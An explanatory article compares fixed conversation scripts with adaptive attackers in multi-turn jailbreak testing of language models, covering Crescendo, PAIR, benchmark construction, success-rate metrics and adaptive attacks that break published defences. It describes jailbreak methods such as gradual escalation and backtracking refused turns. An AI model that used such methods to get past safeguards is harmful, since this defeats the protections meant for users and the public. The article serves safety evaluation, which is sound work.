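# Fixed Conversation Scripts and Adaptive Attackers in AI Safety Testing

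## How a conversation is used to test a model's safeguards

Companies that release language models train them to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions to build a weapon, and often add filters and written rules. These measures are the model's safeguards. Testers check them by trying to obtain prohibited output and recording the model's replies, which is known as red teaming. A message or series of messages that gets past a safeguard is called a jailbreak. Early tests mostly consisted of single messages, but many now run over a whole conversation because a model that refuses a request in the first message sometimes fulfils it in the fifth.

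A tester can run such a conversation in two main ways. The first is to use a fixed script, writing the user's messages before the test and sending them unchanged to every model. The second is to use an adaptive attacker, a person or a second model that reads each reply before writing the next message. The choice affects which failures the tester can find and whether a second tester would find the same ones.

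In an invented example, an online shop runs a chat assistant on a language model and has instructed it never to reveal a staff discount code. The assistant refuses when a customer asks for the code outright. A tester wants to know whether it would reveal the code in a longer conversation.

### Why a model may refuse first and comply later

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it, including the operator's instructions, the user's earlier messages and the model's own earlier replies. The model has no other memory of the conversation. The chance that it refuses a request can therefore change with the text before the request, even when the request is worded identically.

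*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) measured how earlier messages affected whether Meta's Llama 2 70B would comply with a mild request, writing a paragraph containing a swear word. The test used three messages and treated the probability that the reply opened with "Sure" as the chance of compliance. For the second message, that chance was 36.2% on its own and 99.99% when the first message came before it. For the third, it was 17.3% when the first was left out and 99.9% when both came before it. Rewording the third message to name the swear word, instead of referring to the model's own reply, lowered the chance to below 1%. This is one example and a rough measure, so it shows how large the effect can be but is weak evidence of how common it is.

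Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later varied the conversation history more systematically in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*. They kept the final request unchanged and altered only the earlier dialogue. Compliance fell when they removed earlier scenes or shuffled them without changing their content. It also fell when they inserted a refusal, most of all when the refusal came late or replaced the opening scene.

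In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) studied a model's internal activity to find out why multi-turn attacks work. They trained a small classifier to tell the model's activity on harmful text from its activity on harmless text, and the classifier was right on more than 99% of new single-message examples. They then took the final, harmful reply from each of five conversations and varied how many of the earlier turns came before it. The more turns they included, the fewer words of the reply the classifier marked as harmful. This may explain why defences built for single messages work poorly against multi-turn attacks. One such defence, called circuit breakers, had cut the success rate of single-message attacks to an average of 3.8% in its developers' tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that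 automated multi-turn attacks on ten objectives still had a 54.2% success rate against it.

A model's safeguards may weaken less gradually over a conversation than is usually assumed. In the Bullwinkel experiment, the sharpest change usually came with the first extra turn. Li and colleagues measured an internal signal associated with refusal, which fell from 2.35 to 0.13 after a single turn of their procedure and changed little afterwards. Both teams took their internal measurements on versions of Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, and larger current models may behave differently.

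### The target, the attacker and the judge

The target is the model or product whose safeguards the tester wants to check, including its settings. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines the system under test to include the operator's standing instructions and the sampling temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. The shop's assistant and the same model without the shop's instructions are therefore two different targets.

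The attacker writes the messages. With a fixed script, the attacker's work is over before the test begins.

The judge decides whether a reply counts as a safety failure. It may be a person, a rule or another model. In the shop example, a program that searches every reply for the code would be enough. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) uses almost the same rule in one of its 21 scenarios, where an assistant must not put a referral code in any reply it drafts. Harmful advice has no fixed string to search for, so testers often use a model as the judge. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) compared six automatic judges with the majority view of three experts on 100 prompts and replies. The best judge, GPT-4, agreed with the experts in 88% of cases. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore distinguish the judge from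 the standard it stands in for, such as an expert's ruling on whether a reply breaks the company's policy.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, write the exchange between these parties as a loop, and with small changes their notation fits scripts and adaptive attackers alike. Let $x$ be the behaviour, meaning the one prohibited output or action that the test tries to obtain, and let $H_{t-1}$ be the list of messages and replies before turn $t$. A turn is one message and its reply. At each turn the attacker sends a message $q_t$, and then:

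$$r_t \sim M(\,\cdot \mid H_{t-1}, q_t), \qquad e_t = E(r_t, x), \qquad H_t = H_{t-1} \cup \{(q_t, r_t)\}$$

The target $M$ produces a reply $r_t$. The sign $\sim$ means "drawn from", because the same message and history can produce different replies. The judge $E$ gives the reply a score $e_t$, and the new message and reply are added to the history. The attacker, or the program that runs the test, then continues to the next turn, retries, restarts or stops, within limits on turns, retries, restarts and model calls.

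The two kinds of test differ in where $q_t$ comes from. A fixed script depends on the behaviour alone:

$$(q_1, \dots, q_T) = S(x)$$

An adaptive attacker $G$ also uses what has happened so far:

$$q_t \sim G(x,\, H_{t-1},\, e_1, \dots, e_{t-1})$$

Zhang and colleagues call the method "offline" when the messages come from a fixed script and "online" when an adaptive attacker writes them. A fixed script determines only the user's messages. Two targets that receive the same script soon have different conversation histories, because each history includes that target's own replies. With a script, the judge's score only records the outcome, but an adaptive attacker can use the score to choose its next message, so a mistaken score may change the rest of the conversation.

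### Degrees of adaptivity

Several designs fall between a script and a fully adaptive attacker. The table lists them for the shop, from least to most adaptive. The design in the last row adapts in a different place from the one above it, as the next part explains.

| Design | What happens in the shop test | What the target has in its history |
|---|---|---|
| Stored transcript | The tester writes a whole chat, the assistant's side included, and sends it with one last question | The tester's text, with replies that the target never wrote |
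| Fixed messages, live replies | The tester sends the same four questions to every shop assistant | The questions and the target's own replies, refusals included |
| Fixed plan with retries | The tester follows four prepared questions but swaps in a prepared alternative after a refusal | The target's own replies, with or without the refused turn, depending on the design |
| Messages written live | An attacker model reads each answer before it writes the next question | The conversation so far, minus any turn that the attacker has withdrawn |
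| Learning across conversations | An attacker model opens a new chat after each failure and keeps its notes on the old ones | Only the current chat |

*ContextualJailbreak* (2026), an example of the first design, sends the target an entire simulated dialogue in a single call. Such a test shows how the target continues a conversation, but not whether it would have reached that point by itself. It may matter less than one would expect that the target's earlier replies are invented. When Bullwinkel and colleagues pasted a real conversation into one user message, so that the earlier replies were no longer labelled as the assistant's, the internal activity they measured was nearly the same. However, the target model had written those replies itself, unlike the replies in a simulated dialogue.

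*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a large benchmark that uses fixed user messages and live replies from the tested model. It contains 10,389 sequences of two to six user messages, covering 2,665 harmful intents. No message depends on the tested model's answers. Fixed scripts can still come from an adaptive search, however. The team generated these sequences with models that it retrained over several rounds on whatever had succeeded against a set of other models.

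*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) uses the half-scripted design to test methods for removing hazardous knowledge from a model. Each test has five turns. The first four come from a prepared bank of prompts, with at most two substitutions depending on whether the model complies or refuses, and the fifth always contains the same multiple-choice question. The paper calls this procedure Crescendo, after an attack introduced by Russinovich and colleagues. In that attack, the attacker begins with harmless questions and builds each new message on the target's last reply. In the original automated version, a model writes every message during the conversation, so tests that share an attack's name can differ in how adaptive they are.

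Tests that share the name Crescendo can differ in how many turns and rephrasings they allow. Russinovich and colleagues allowed ten rounds and ten rephrasings after refusals, while *PsychoPass* (2026) allowed eight turns and two rephrasings.

### Adapting within a conversation and across attempts

An attacker can learn from the target during an attempt or between attempts, and writers on the subject often conflate the two. An attempt is one try at a behaviour, either in a new conversation or after a return to an earlier point in the old one. During an attempt, the attacker can base its next message on the target's latest reply. After a failed attempt, it can use what it learned in a new one, where the target has no record of the failure.

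PAIR, the method of Chao and colleagues, works in the second way. An attacker model proposes a prompt, the target answers, and the attacker revises the prompt using the answer and its score. The attacker sees the full record of earlier attempts, but the target answers each prompt "without context or history", as if it were the first message of a new conversation. PAIR therefore cannot exploit context that builds up over a conversation.

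The Crescendo attack adapts within a conversation but hardly at all across conversations. The target model keeps the conversation history, and each of the attacker's messages depends on it. But when Russinovich and colleagues repeat the attack on the same behaviour, their algorithm clears both the target's and the attacker's histories before each run, so each new run starts without anything the attacker learned in earlier ones.

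Backtracking means removing a refused message from the target's history so that the attacker can try another. In Crescendo, the message stays in the attacker's history, marked as refused, so the attacker can learn from the failed attempt while the target has no record of it. Users of a chat product with an edit button can also backtrack. Without one, users cannot take a message back, so a test that allows backtracking gives the attacker an option that these users lack.

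Results can change considerably depending on whether the target retains earlier rounds. In the default set-up of Jain and colleagues, the attacker has up to 15 rounds and retains them all, but each round opens a new session with the target. The rounds are therefore separate attempts, although the paper's title describes a multi-turn benchmark. On three scenarios, they also tested a target that retained the earlier rounds, giving the attacker the same instructions. The attack succeeded in 31 of 54 trials against the target without memory and in 17 of 54 against the one with memory.

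This differs from the experiments in which a longer history made compliance more likely, probably because the histories had different content. A Crescendo conversation consists mostly of harmless questions that the model answers, whereas the record of a failed attack contains suspicious requests and refusals, and Li and colleagues found that a refusal in the history lowers later compliance. Jain and colleagues did not test this explanation.

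### Counting successes

Testers usually sum up their results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of behaviours or trials in which the judge records a failure. When they allow several attempts at each behaviour, they often report ASR@k, which counts a behaviour as a success for the attacker if at least one of up to $k$ attempts works. With $n$ behaviours, and $s_{ij} = 1$ when attempt $j$ at behaviour $i$ succeeds and 0 when it does not:

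$$\text{ASR@}k = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{1 \le j \le k} s_{ij}$$

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) give an equivalent formula in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* and point out that the result is a fraction of goals, not of individual responses. Chouldechova and colleagues consider the measure's name misleading because it suggests a share of attacks.

Suppose the shop has forbidden its assistant to reveal 20 things, including the staff code, and the tester makes three attempts at each. The assistant reveals four of the 20 on the first attempt, so ASR@1 is 20%. It reveals nine in at least one of the three attempts, so ASR@3 is 45%. Of the 60 attempts, 15 succeed, so the share of successful trials is 25%. A stricter count includes only the things revealed in all three attempts, and if there are two of these, it gives 10%. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses this stricter count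 because it focuses on how reliably an attack works.

An attack that often fails on a single run can still succeed at least once on nearly every request if it is repeated. Russinovich and colleagues ran their automated attack against GPT-4 ten times on each of 50 harmful requests. It succeeded in 56.2% of runs, and at least once on 98% of the requests.

Turns should be treated separately from attempts. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) bases its standard rate only on a conversation's last reply, and adds a second rate that treats each turn up to a limit $T$ as a chance to succeed. If the shop's assistant gives away the code in its second reply but its fourth and last reply is harmless, the leak doesn't count toward the standard rate.

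Studies also differ in what they count in the denominator. Song and colleagues divide by the number of scripts in their benchmark rather than the number of harmful intents, so an intent with many scripts affects the final score more than one with few.

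## The case for fixed scripts

A tester who compares two models wants any difference in their scores to come from the models. With a fixed script, both models receive the same user messages, so neither can score worse because it faced harder ones. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) use this argument in *Jailbreak Distillation* against running a fresh automated attack on every model. Such attacks produce different prompts for each model, often with unequal computing budgets, and small changes in their settings can greatly change the success rate.

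Companies can also use a fixed set to compare a new model with an older one. In the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking (the safety report that accompanies the model), OpenAI compares it with GPT-5.2 Thinking on the same benchmark. The two perform about equally overall, but the newer model does significantly better on self-harm and non-violent illicit activity. OpenAI notes that results vary somewhat and that an older model's figures may differ from those published at its launch, so rerunning the old model is safer than copying its score from an earlier report.

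The research organisation FAR.AI argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that comparing a model with its previous version shows whether it has improved, but not whether it is secure or how it compares with competitors' models. Companies need a common test to find that out. FAR.AI's own test automatically recombines parts of known attacks rather than using conversation scripts, but a script is probably the simplest common test for several companies to run.

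Anyone who has the script can also see what the tester asked and decide whether each request was really harmful. Reviewers can do this before the test and remove bad items. Testers can publish the transcripts of an adaptive attack too, but reviewers can only check them after the test, and each target produces a new set.

### Comparing two models on the same scripts

Identical messages also make small differences between models easier to detect. Suppose a tester sends 200 scripts to models A and B, with these results:

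| | Script breaks B | Script does not break B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Script breaks A** | 20 | 18 | 38 |
| **Script does not break A** | 6 | 156 | 162 |
| **Total** | 26 | 174 | 200 |

The 20 scripts that break both models and the 156 that break neither give no information about which model is weaker. Only the other 24 do. If the models were equally vulnerable, each of these 24 would be as likely to break A alone as B alone, like the toss of a fair coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6, in either direction, is:

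$$p = 2 \sum_{i=0}^{6} \binom{24}{i} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{24} \approx 0.02$$

This is McNemar's exact test. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a study of language models for Yiddish, uses it to compare two models on the same words, and explains that the test is more powerful than an unpaired one because it controls for item difficulty.

If the tester treated 38 of 200 and 26 of 200 as independent samples rather than paired ones, the usual test would give a p-value of about 0.10. The difference is 6 percentage points either way, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 11 points with pairing and from about −1 to 13 without it. The tester would need many more scripts to reach the same precision without pairing.

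An adaptive tester can also pair results by trying to elicit the same 200 behaviours from both models. This controls for the difficulty of each behaviour, but not for how good the attacker's messages were in each attempt.

The calculation assumes that each script is a separate piece of evidence. Collections often contain several scripts for one request, and a model that fails on one is likely to fail on the others. The test then understates the uncertainty, unless the tester groups the scripts by request. A small p-value also supports a conclusion only about scripts like these. If their writers had developed them against an earlier version of model A, A might do worse for that reason alone.

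### How testers build a collection

*SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) relied mainly on human writers for its 4,053 conversations, each three to ten turns long. About half are in Chinese and half in English, and they cover six areas: fairness, legality, morality, aggression, ethics and privacy.

Each conversation starts from one of the six areas, one of seven attack methods and one of 22 settings, such as healthcare or employment. An annotator writes the first message, and GPT-4, Doubao or ChatGLM answers it. The annotator writes the next message in response to the answer, and continues until the conversation is long enough or the attack has clearly succeeded or failed. The scripts therefore began as adaptive attacks, although the annotators adapted to a different model from the one a tester later examines.

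About 15 annotators check all of one another's conversations for completeness, natural language and correct use of the attack method. Experts then sample 20% to 50% of each day's work. If fewer than 95% of the sampled items pass, the annotators must review the whole day's batch again.

SafeDialBench stores the assistant's turns, which come from GPT-4, Doubao or ChatGLM. During a test, the target model receives the original conversation as its history and writes only the reply being tested. A judge model scores each reply from 1 to 10 on whether the target recognises the risk, handles it safely and keeps to its position. A conversation's score is that of its lowest-scoring turn, and a score below 7 counts as a successful attack.

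Of the 19 models that Cao and colleagues tested, Baichuan2-7B-Chat had the highest ASR, at 69.6%, and ChatGPT-4o had the lowest. Safety scores fell markedly after the fourth turn with one attack method. Gradually changing the topic was among the least effective methods. This is surprising because Crescendo, which also moves gradually towards its goal, has been successful, possibly because it builds on the target's own replies, which a stored conversation can't do.

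The results varied little when the team ran 300 of the conversations three times, with a standard deviation of at most 3 percentage points in each model's ASR. The level of the ASR is less certain because it depends on the cut-off of 7. For the 18 models tested in both languages, average scores in every area were between 6.64 and 8.33. Many conversations probably scored close to 7, so a slightly stricter or more lenient judge could change the ASR considerably.

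Song and colleagues built MultiBreak largely by machine. They took harmful requests from nine single-message collections and conversations from five multi-turn ones. After removing near-duplicates and items that were not really harmful, they had 3,010 requests and 2,201 conversations. They trained models to write scripts from this material and then repeated four steps:

1. The script-writing model produces three scripts for each remaining request, with two to six messages each.
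2. Four open models answer the scripts, and two judge models rate the answers.
3. The team keeps a script if it succeeds in at least 75% of the combinations of model and judge and still resembles the original request. Another model rewrites scripts with mixed results, and the team discards the rest.
4. The team removes the requests for which it now has a successful script and retrains the script-writing model on the larger collection.

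In a MultiBreak test, the target generates all of its replies live. With Llama Guard as the judge, MultiBreak's scripts jailbroke GPT-4.1-mini 74.8% of the time on a single attempt, compared with 40.2% for the next best collection, a set of human-written attack conversations. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the figures were 80.4% and 70.1%.

These high rates are partly due to the team keeping only scripts that had already worked on several models. The ASR therefore measures how often proven attacks work on a new target, not how often a typical attempt succeeds. The selection also changed the mix of topics. High-risk advice in regulated fields, such as medicine and law, grew from 8.2% of the original requests to 24.8% of the final scripts, while fraud fell from 20.2% to 8.7%, so a model that often gives unsafe medical advice will score worse on MultiBreak than it would have on the original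 mix.

Scripts chosen in this way can compete with attacks that a model generates for each test. When Song and colleagues allowed one attempt per request against GPT-4.1-mini, the MultiBreak scripts had a success rate of 71.0%, compared with 49.9% for X-Teaming and 38.0% for ActorAttack, two automated multi-turn attacks. The comparison favours the scripts, however, because the team had already tried them out on other models and the two attacks normally have larger budgets.

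MultiBreak also shows that a comparison using identical messages can still be unfair if the judge makes more mistakes on one target than on another. In a check against human reviewers, Llama Guard wrongly marked 60% of the harmless replies from a small DeepSeek model as harmful, but none of those from GPT-4.1-mini. The GPT-4o-mini judge missed most of the DeepSeek replies that the reviewers considered harmful. On the same scripts, the DeepSeek model's measured ASR was 83.3% with Llama Guard and 26.6% with GPT-4o-mini.

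### When the next message does not fit

A fixed script can't change in response to the target's answers. Suppose the third question in the shop test asks the assistant to shorten the list of discounts it has just given. If the assistant refused to give a list, the question makes no sense, and a harmless reply to it is weak evidence that the safeguards work.

*Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a benchmark for spoken conversation, gives every model the same conversation history, with stored replies, and scores only the final reply. If models gave their own earlier replies and the first differed even slightly from the expected answer, the later recorded questions and the scoring criteria might no longer fit.

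Song and colleagues kept the target model's live replies and checked how well their MultiBreak scripts fitted them. They had GPT-4.1-mini rate how naturally each conversation flowed, from 1 to 5, then rescaled the ratings to 0 to 1. When GPT-4.1-mini was also the target, MultiBreak averaged 0.947, compared with 0.879 for ActorAttack, which generates its conversations during the attack. With Llama 3.1 8B as the target, MultiBreak averaged 0.706 and ActorAttack 0.756.

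The models' different ways of refusing may explain the change. Song and colleagues observed that Llama tends to refuse briefly and end the discussion, while GPT-4.1-mini rarely refuses outright. If refusals make later messages fit the conversation badly, scripts work worst on the most cautious targets. These targets would face a weaker test than the others even though all targets received the same messages, and their lead in the scores would be too large.

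Stored replies solve this problem but require the target to continue from answers it might never have given. *CONFETTI* (2025), a benchmark for models that operate software during a conversation, uses stored correct answers and acknowledges that a model can imitate them, which makes its later performance look better than it would be in real use. In a safety test, the error could go in either direction, because cooperative stored replies might encourage the target to comply and stored refusals might make it more cautious.

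The effect may be small for some attacks. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues also store the assistant's replies in the multi-turn version of their benchmark. For one attack, they found no notable difference in how well conversations worked on the model that had written the replies and on three others. All four were small open models, so this is limited evidence about larger ones.

Researchers can measure the influence of earlier replies directly by holding the user's messages constant. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) does this for general tasks rather than safety. It replays completed conversations with the same user messages but different assistant replies to see whether the final result changes. Safety researchers have also replayed saved attacks to measure how much less effective an attack is when it can't react to the target.

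### Scripts in training data

Once a script is public, it may end up in the training data for companies' next models. A model could then learn to refuse the script's messages without becoming safer in general. Its score would improve, making comparisons with a model that had never seen the script unfair.

*GuardNet* (2026) gives an extreme example from a classifier that detects attacks. The classifier had a perfect F1 score of 1.000 on a test set that overlapped with public data, but scored 0.000 on 200 prompts it had not seen. (F1 combines the share of attacks that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.) The two sets may differ in other ways too, so memorisation may not explain the whole drop. A small classifier's result also doesn't show how much a chat model's score would change.

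Testers can reduce the risk by keeping their scripts private. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has 12,000 confidential prompts for official results and another 12,000 of the same kind for practice. A tenth of the practice set is public so outsiders can see what the test is like, and developers can request the rest. MLCommons also holds prompts in reserve. If a model does much worse on these than on the official set, it has probably been fitted too closely to the official prompts.

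Keeping scripts secret weakens one of the main arguments for them, since outsiders can no longer inspect every item. The secrecy is also incomplete, because when a tester sends private prompts to a model on a company's servers, the company receives them. The tester must then rely on the company's agreement not to train on them.

### Scripts that go out of date

Even a collection that never leaks becomes less useful as models improve. In its system card for GPT-5, OpenAI reported that recent models scored nearly perfectly on its standard set of prohibited requests, so the set no longer showed whether a new model was safer than the last. OpenAI planned to replace it with a harder one.

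It can be hard to tell whether a collection has reached this point. Song and colleagues tried four older multi-turn collections on GPT-5. Their success rates were between 0.6% and 8.7% with Llama Guard as the judge, which suggests that they were almost exhausted, but between 42% and 52% with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The team also generated 880 new scripts with its own method, using a different open model as the target. These succeeded against GPT-5 in 32.4% of cases according to Llama Guard and 54.9% according to GPT-4o-mini. New scripts can therefore find failures that old ones miss, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on the judge.

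Cao and colleagues plan to expand SafeDialBench every year. Human writers make this slow and expensive, so Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues designed Jailbreak Distillation to produce a new fixed set with little human work. They start with 200 prohibited requests from HarmBench, a widely used collection, and four small open models, which they call development models. They run existing attack methods against these models, four methods for single messages and four for conversations, and put all the resulting prompts in a pool. They then test every prompt on all four development models and count how many it breaks:

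$$s(p) = \sum_{M \in D} J\big(g, M(p)\big)$$

Here $D$ is the set of development models, $g$ is the original request behind prompt $p$, and $J$ is 1 if the judge finds that the model's reply fulfils the request and 0 if not. The simplest selection rule keeps the 500 prompts with the highest counts. Another rule takes the best prompt for each of the 200 requests, then fills the other 300 places by count. Every target receives the same final set. To replace the set, the team adds newer models or attacks and runs the procedure again.

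The selected prompts also worked well on models that were not used to select them. On ten such models, the best single-message set had an average ASR of 81.8% and the best multi-turn set 78.1%. Random choices from the same pools reached only 53.1% and 46.0%, so most of the improvement over the older benchmarks in the study came from the selection. In a wider test on 13 models, including larger, newer and specialised ones, the single-message set had an ASR above 60% on every model and, on ten of them, above the average for the development models.

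The prompts transferred poorly to one of the ten models in the main test, a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers. The single-message set had an ASR of only 7.0% against it, yet the automated multi-turn attacks that Bullwinkel and colleagues ran against the same defence succeeded more than half the time. The two studies used different requests and judges, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a low score on a fixed set may mean only that the set lacks the kind of attack the target is vulnerable to.

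A new edition is useful for comparisons only if it ranks models in roughly the same order as the old one. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues tested this by building a second set without any of the original 500 prompts. In 41 of the 45 possible pairings of the ten models, the same model was more vulnerable on both sets. They also found little sign of bias for or against models related to those used in development. When they removed the Llama models from development, the ASR for the much larger Llama 3.1 70B fell from 93.8% to 93.6%.

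A prompt set that breaks more models can be worse at telling them apart. The single-message set with the highest average ASR produced clearly separate confidence intervals for 71.1% of model pairs. A set that spread its prompts more evenly over the 200 requests had a lower average ASR, 73.3%, but separated 84.4% of pairs. When nearly every prompt breaks nearly every model, few prompts can show a difference between models. Comparing confidence intervals also ignores that all the models received the same prompts, so a paired test would probably separate more pairs.

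Replacing the prompts makes it harder to track models over time, because scores on the new edition aren't comparable with scores on the old one. Testers have to run the older models again, which is impossible if a company has withdrawn them. The new prompts also come only from existing attack methods, so Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues present their benchmark as a complement to red teaming by people or models.

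## The case for adaptive attackers

A person who wants prohibited output from a model can respond to a refusal by rewording the request, asking for only part of it, or returning to it after discussing a related subject. A fixed script can't change in response to a refusal. Suppose the shop's assistant has learned to refuse any question that contains the words "discount code". It refuses all four questions in the tester's script and passes the test. But a customer who gets the same refusal might then ask what staff type in at the checkout, and the assistant might tell them.

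A sample of ordinary conversations may be enough to estimate how often ordinary users receive harmful replies. But it is a poor way to find out whether a determined person can get past the safeguards, because the failures that person looks for may be very rare in ordinary use. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, so the system would almost certainly look the same as one that never fails. An attacker who deliberately searches for an input that causes the failure may still find one.

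### Lessons from adversarial examples

The argument comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a machine-learning system give a wrong answer. The best-known are images with changes too small to alter what they show. In the 2010s, researchers published many defences, and others soon broke most of them. Carlini and colleagues blamed developers' testing, which often used existing attacks with default settings. Those attacks were tuned to earlier defences, so they could fail against a new one merely because they didn't suit it. Resisting such non-adaptive attacks is therefore necessary for security but not sufficient.

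*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of how it works. If the developers then change the defence, they need a new attack. Even developers who accept this principle can apply it badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose developers had all tried to test them adaptively. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, and the team concluded that adaptive attacks must be tuned to each defence.

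In this literature, "adaptive" means that the attack is designed for a particular defence. In conversation tests, it means that the attacker's next message depends on the target's replies. An automated attacker can react to every reply and still follow the same general instructions against every target, as PAIR and Crescendo do. By the older definition, these attacks are generic, and a target that resists them has passed only a moderately hard test.

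### Published defences for language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) applied the older standard to language models. They examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads, such as an email). Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but had tested them with fixed collections of known attacks or generic automated attacks with small computing budgets.

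For each defence, the team chose the method it thought most likely to succeed. One method used a model to repeatedly rewrite the most promising attacks so far, and another retrained the attacker model on its results. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which rely on extra instructions to the model, had let through as few as 1% of the attacks in a fixed set, but they let through more than 95% of the adaptive attacks. For MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on examples of attacks, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. PIGuard, the most resistant of the attack detectors, still failed 71% of the time.

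The MELON defence detects hidden instructions by running the model a second time with a different task and comparing the two runs. The search attack beat it 76% of the time when the attacker did not know how it worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker did. Most of the success in this case came from a strong general search, and tailoring the attack to the defence added 19 percentage points.

The study doesn't show how much of the increase came from reacting to the target, because the adaptive attacks also had far more computing power than the original tests. Those used against detectors received the detector's confidence score, which an ordinary user wouldn't see. Most of the attacks searched for a single effective input rather than holding a conversation. Still, the study is strong evidence that a score near zero on a fixed set is a poor predictor of how a defence will do against someone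 who works at breaking it.

In the tests described earlier, single-message attacks on circuit breakers succeeded less than a tenth of the time and automated multi-turn attacks about half the time. Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker model against the defence and reached a 100% success rate on HarmBench. The requests and judges varied between tests, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference in success rates.

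### PAIR

Few testers can design a new attack for every model, so many use a general-purpose attacker that adjusts its messages automatically. PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which Chao and colleagues introduced in 2023, is an early and simple example. It has three parts: an attacker model, a target and a judge. They work in a loop:

1. The attacker model receives the behaviour and writes a prompt.
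2. The target answers the prompt without seeing any earlier ones.
3. The judge decides whether the answer counts as a success.
4. If it doesn't, the attacker model receives the prompt, the answer and the score, writes a short assessment of what to improve, and produces a new prompt.

PAIR runs 30 of these loops, which its developers call streams, in parallel. Each stream can try up to three prompts, and the search ends when a prompt succeeds or all 90 have failed. The streams start from three different sets of instructions, so they don't all try the same approach.

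PAIR uses many short streams because of an experiment with streams of up to 12 prompts. Successes were most common on the first or second prompt, and each later prompt added fewer. In streams of more than 50 prompts, the attacker model got stuck and repeated itself. PAIR's results therefore probably depend more on the number of fresh starts than on the attacker's reactions.

Chao and colleagues tested seven models on 100 behaviours from JailbreakBench, a public collection. The open model Mixtral 8x7B wrote the prompts, and Llama Guard was the judge. For comparison, they tried ten popular jailbreak templates shared online, changing only the behaviour inserted into each template.

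| Target | PAIR | Average for a fixed template |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 88% | 56% |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 17% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 0% |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 0% |
| Claude-2 | 0% | 0% |

The difference on GPT-4 is large, but the comparison favours PAIR. PAIR could make up to 90 attempts at each behaviour, whereas the other column gives the average rate for one template. The templates were also well known by then, so companies could have trained their models to refuse them. Fixed tests in general have this weakness, which is part of the case for generating new messages.

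PAIR's successful searches were short, averaging 23.7 prompts per success on GPT-4 and 10.0 on Vicuna. Its results also depended on the attacker model. With Vicuna as the target, Mixtral succeeded on 88% of behaviours, Vicuna on 78% and GPT-3.5 on 69%. Chao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's safety training made it a worse attacker, and that it was harder to hold to the required format. A tester who used GPT-3.5 as the attacker would have concluded that Vicuna was safer than a tester who used Mixtral would have.

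### Crescendo in human hands

The Crescendo attack was designed for conversations that build up gradually, which PAIR can't use. Russinovich and Salem (2025) argue in *Crescendo* that the attack is closer to how real users might behave than attacks built from strange strings of characters. They add that it doesn't work on systems that keep no conversation history.

Russinovich and colleagues first carried out the attack by hand. They tried ten tasks on each of seven models, including GPT-4, Claude-2, Claude-3, Gemini Ultra and Llama 3 70B, with at most four attempts per task. When a model refused, they edited the message and sent it again, or started a new chat if the product had no edit function. They succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task, failing only to get drug-making instructions from Gemini Ultra. In two of the successes, both on Gemini Pro, the model finished the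 text but a separate filter in the chat product blocked it.

Claude-2 failed on all ten tasks, although PAIR had succeeded on none of 100 behaviours against a version of the same model. The tasks were different, and some were milder than those in JailbreakBench. Still, the contrast shows that PAIR's failure was weak evidence that the model would resist other attackers.

Working with these conversations made the team doubt that anyone could build a good fixed dataset of them. Each message depends on the target's last answer, so a message written for one model may refer to something that another model never wrote. The team proposed running its automated attacker on each new model instead. In 2024, they wrote that existing benchmarks consisted of single messages. SafeDialBench and MultiBreak have since shown that large multi-turn collections are possible, but their makers had to store the assistant's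 replies or accept that some messages won't fit the target's answers.

Another experiment supports the idea that the target's own words matter. Using the swear-word request from the earlier turn-skipping test, the team fed Llama 2 its own previous answer one sentence at a time and measured the chance of compliance after each. The chance rose as the answer grew longer, except when a sentence described the subject as controversial. It still reached 100% when the team removed the most influential sentence. The accumulated text seems to have mattered more than any one phrase, at least for this mild request.

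### How the automated attacker works

Crescendomation, the automated form of Crescendo, uses GPT-4 to write the messages. The team introduced it in 2024 and Russinovich and colleagues presented the final paper at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. GPT-4 receives a description of the method and some examples of successful conversations. In each round, the program does the following:

1. The attacker model summarises the target's last reply and writes the next message, using its record of earlier messages, summaries and scores.
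2. The target answers with the whole conversation in view.
3. A refusal judge checks whether the target refused or a filter stopped the reply. If so, the program removes the message from the target's history, and the attacker model tries a different one in the next round.
4. Otherwise, a judge estimates how fully the reply accomplishes the task, as a percentage, and decides whether it counts as a success.
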